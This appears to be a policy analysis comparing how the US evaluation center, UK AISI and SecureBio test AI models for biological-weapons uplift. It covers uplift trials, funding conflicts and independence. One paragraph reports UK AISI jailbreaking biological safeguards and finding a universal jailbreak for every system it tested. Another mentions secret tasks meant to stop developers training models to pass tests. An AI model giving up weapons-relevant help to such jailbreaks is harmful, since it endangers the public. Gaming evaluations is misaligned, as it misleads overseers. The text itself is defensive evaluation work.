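| Designing plasmids, circles of DNA used in genetic engineering | Models could search the web and run biology software | Models found the right sequences but struggled to join them in the correct order |

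The figure of 4.7 compares odds, not success rates. If 10% of the people using only the internet had written a feasible procedure, for example, about 34% of those with AI would have done so. Writing a feasible plan is also far from making a virus. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, only about 5% of the people with AI completed the core laboratory tasks.

UK AISI checked some AI-written procedures in a laboratory and found that they could work. It also reported that novices with AI had succeeded at hard laboratory tasks in its internal studies, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. That correlation is weaker evidence than a comparison with novices who had no AI, because diligent people may both ask more questions and work more carefully. The troubleshooting results also call for caution because AI models graded the answers, and UK AISI was still working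 on how to check such grading.

In the joint tests of 2024, the US institute found that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 were weaker than experts at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. UK AISI withheld its own biological findings on both models, but it now says that the first model to beat experts on its troubleshooting questions appeared in mid-2024, before either of those two came out. The results may not conflict, because the two bodies used different questions and experts, and UK AISI does not name the model. But for a year the public had only the US results, which were more reassuring. Having two government testers is useful partly because one may notice an ability that the other's questions miss.

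UK AISI is also ahead in attacking biological safeguards. When it compared two leading models released six months apart, an expert needed about ten minutes to get past the first model's protections with a publicly known method, while the second took more than seven hours and a new universal jailbreak. UK AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. It cautioned that getting a model to answer does not prove that the answer is accurate or that a novice could use it.

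An American official can't learn from UK AISI's publications which model on the market is the most capable in biology, because the institute combined its biology results across models and didn't name the models. Its reports on individual models are mostly about hacking, including the one on GPT-5.5. The center's short passage in OpenAI's system card appears to be the only public finding by any government on GPT-5.5 and biology. UK AISI may well have tested GPT-5.5 on biology and given OpenAI the results, and it could share them with the US government too, but the American public would not know.

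Britain has also started to publish work on biological AI models, which the center has not done. On October 26, 2026, UK AISI released two studies. In one, it tested whether removing hazardous data before training makes open-weight protein models safer. The method worked and left other abilities largely intact, but further training might undo its effect. In the other, it tested whether AI coding agents could rebuild published biological tools from limited information. If they can, a university that restricts downloads of a dangerous tool gets less protection than it expects, because an agent may be able to rebuild the tool from the paper describing it.

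### The AI Biosecurity Lab

The British government announced the AI Biosecurity Lab on October 24, 2026, alongside the extra money for UK AISI. It promised £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to its description of the lab, which The St Kitts Nevis Observer republished as *Great Britain*. OpenAI is to provide £100 million in computing and credits for its models, and access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic is to provide up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind and Basecamp Research, a London company that builds biological AI models, will also take part.

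The lab will be an independent non-profit, and its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and to speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. The Hindustan Times reported a second aim, making sure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. The government says the lab's research should strengthen resilience to risks from AI, but it doesn't list testing companies' models among the lab's tasks. The lab is therefore no substitute for the center, although its detection tools could help if a safeguard failed.

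The biosecurity lab's funding would also make it an awkward judge of AI models. Up to two-thirds of its announced resources come from two of the companies whose models most need testing, and model credits are useful only for work with those companies' products. UK AISI is separate and publicly funded. But the government now wants help from OpenAI and Anthropic while UK AISI looks for their mistakes, which could make officials more reluctant to embarrass them. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab with OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google*, described Britain as trying to act as an "honest broker" in monitoring AI. That role would be hard to keep if the companies' contributions influenced what UK AISI published.

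### Private evaluators

SecureBio has published the rules it follows when it tests a model for a developer. It asks for a version as close as possible to the one the public will get, and for another without filters or safety training. The developer can refuse to provide the second. SecureBio promises to say in its public report if it thinks its access was too limited to judge the model properly.

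Some companies pay SecureBio to cover the cost of the tests, and others pay nothing. SecureBio discloses which arrangement applied and refuses payment that depends on the results. The developer sees the report before publication and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but has no right to remove unfavorable results. SecureBio also withholds material that could help someone cause harm, and discloses whether the omissions affect its conclusions.

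SecureBio also tries to stop companies from training their models to pass its tests. It keeps some tasks secret, compares scores on these with scores on the tasks it shares, and gives developers only overall results. If SecureBio also runs the secret tasks for the government, this partly addresses the worry that the center would learn nothing new from a supplier whose tests the companies already use.

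Most recently, SecureBio worked under these rules on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that it assessed before release. For GPT-5.5, it published its own report in addition to the account in OpenAI's system card. The center has published nothing of its own on either model's biological capabilities. Scale AI and Active Site, which ran the trials with novices, are private groups too.

A private evaluator can also check a developer's decisions after release. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launched with filters that blocked many ordinary biology questions, and in August 2026 the company cut those false blocks by about 85%, according to the Hindustan Times. Anthropic also said the model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Loosening the filters helps researchers, but it might also let more dangerous requests through. SecureBio or UK AISI could test for this with hostile prompts,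 without classified information.

The main weakness of private testing is that it happens only if the developer wants it. The Associated Press reported that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms, but that the companies can limit those firms' access or stop using them. SecureBio's rules protect its findings but can't make a company submit a model for testing.

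### Knowledge of weapons

Some of the information that would make a biological test realistic is secret, such as the steps at which past weapons programs failed. UK AISI can handle secrets. Its virologist must pass Developed Vetting, a British security check that usually requires about ten years' residence in the UK, and its chemistry and biology team works with the security services. The United States shares intelligence with Britain, but American agencies may be reluctant to put their most sensitive knowledge of weapons into tests that another government runs.

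SecureBio briefed national security officials on AI models in 2025, according to its review of the year. Officials evidently value its results, but briefing them does not give SecureBio access to the government's secrets.

The center has an advantage here, though an unproven one, because it can test models in classified settings with specialists from agencies that study weapons. Its work with government partners on GPT-5.5 is the best public sign that it draws on their knowledge, but no public evidence confirms that it has run a classified biological test.

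The US Energy Department could also do the work. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) studied how much AI improves people's practical skills. Most of the researchers were biologists at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons for the department. Los Alamos has the laboratories and scientists that the center lacks, so it is better placed to run trials with people. The center would contribute its agreements with five developers, which already let staff from other agencies join its tests.

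### Independence and the duty to report

The center is publicly funded, so it avoids the pressure that private evaluators face when developers pay for their tests. Like SecureBio and UK AISI, it still depends on developers for access. The White House can also tell it what to publish and who should lead it, a pressure the other two largely escape. At present SecureBio is freer than the center to publish an unwelcome biological finding about an American model.

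The center has a formal duty to Americans that the others lack. UK AISI works for the British government, and a non-profit chooses its own obligations. If the center missed a dangerous ability, Congress could call its officials to explain why. The Associated Press compared AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. The center tests AI models, but it publishes little and its standards are voluntary. The department above it can also ignore Congress for long periods, as Lofgren's unanswered letters show. Americans will learn more about how good AI models are at biology from the British report than from anything the center has published.

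### Power to act on a result

None of the three can stop a release. UK AISI can persuade a company to fix a weakness, and it told The Star that companies report back after trying to fix one. SecureBio can publish its findings, which may embarrass a company into acting. The center can do what UK AISI does, and it also belongs to the department that can restrict exports, as Lutnick did with Anthropic's models in June. SecureBio can reach that department only as an outsider, as it did when it addressed an advisory committee on export controls in 2025.

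Leaving the testing to Britain is also risky because the June order's ban on use by foreign nationals would, on its face, cover British testers. Officials could exempt UK AISI, but its access to American models would then depend on the Commerce Department as well as the developer.
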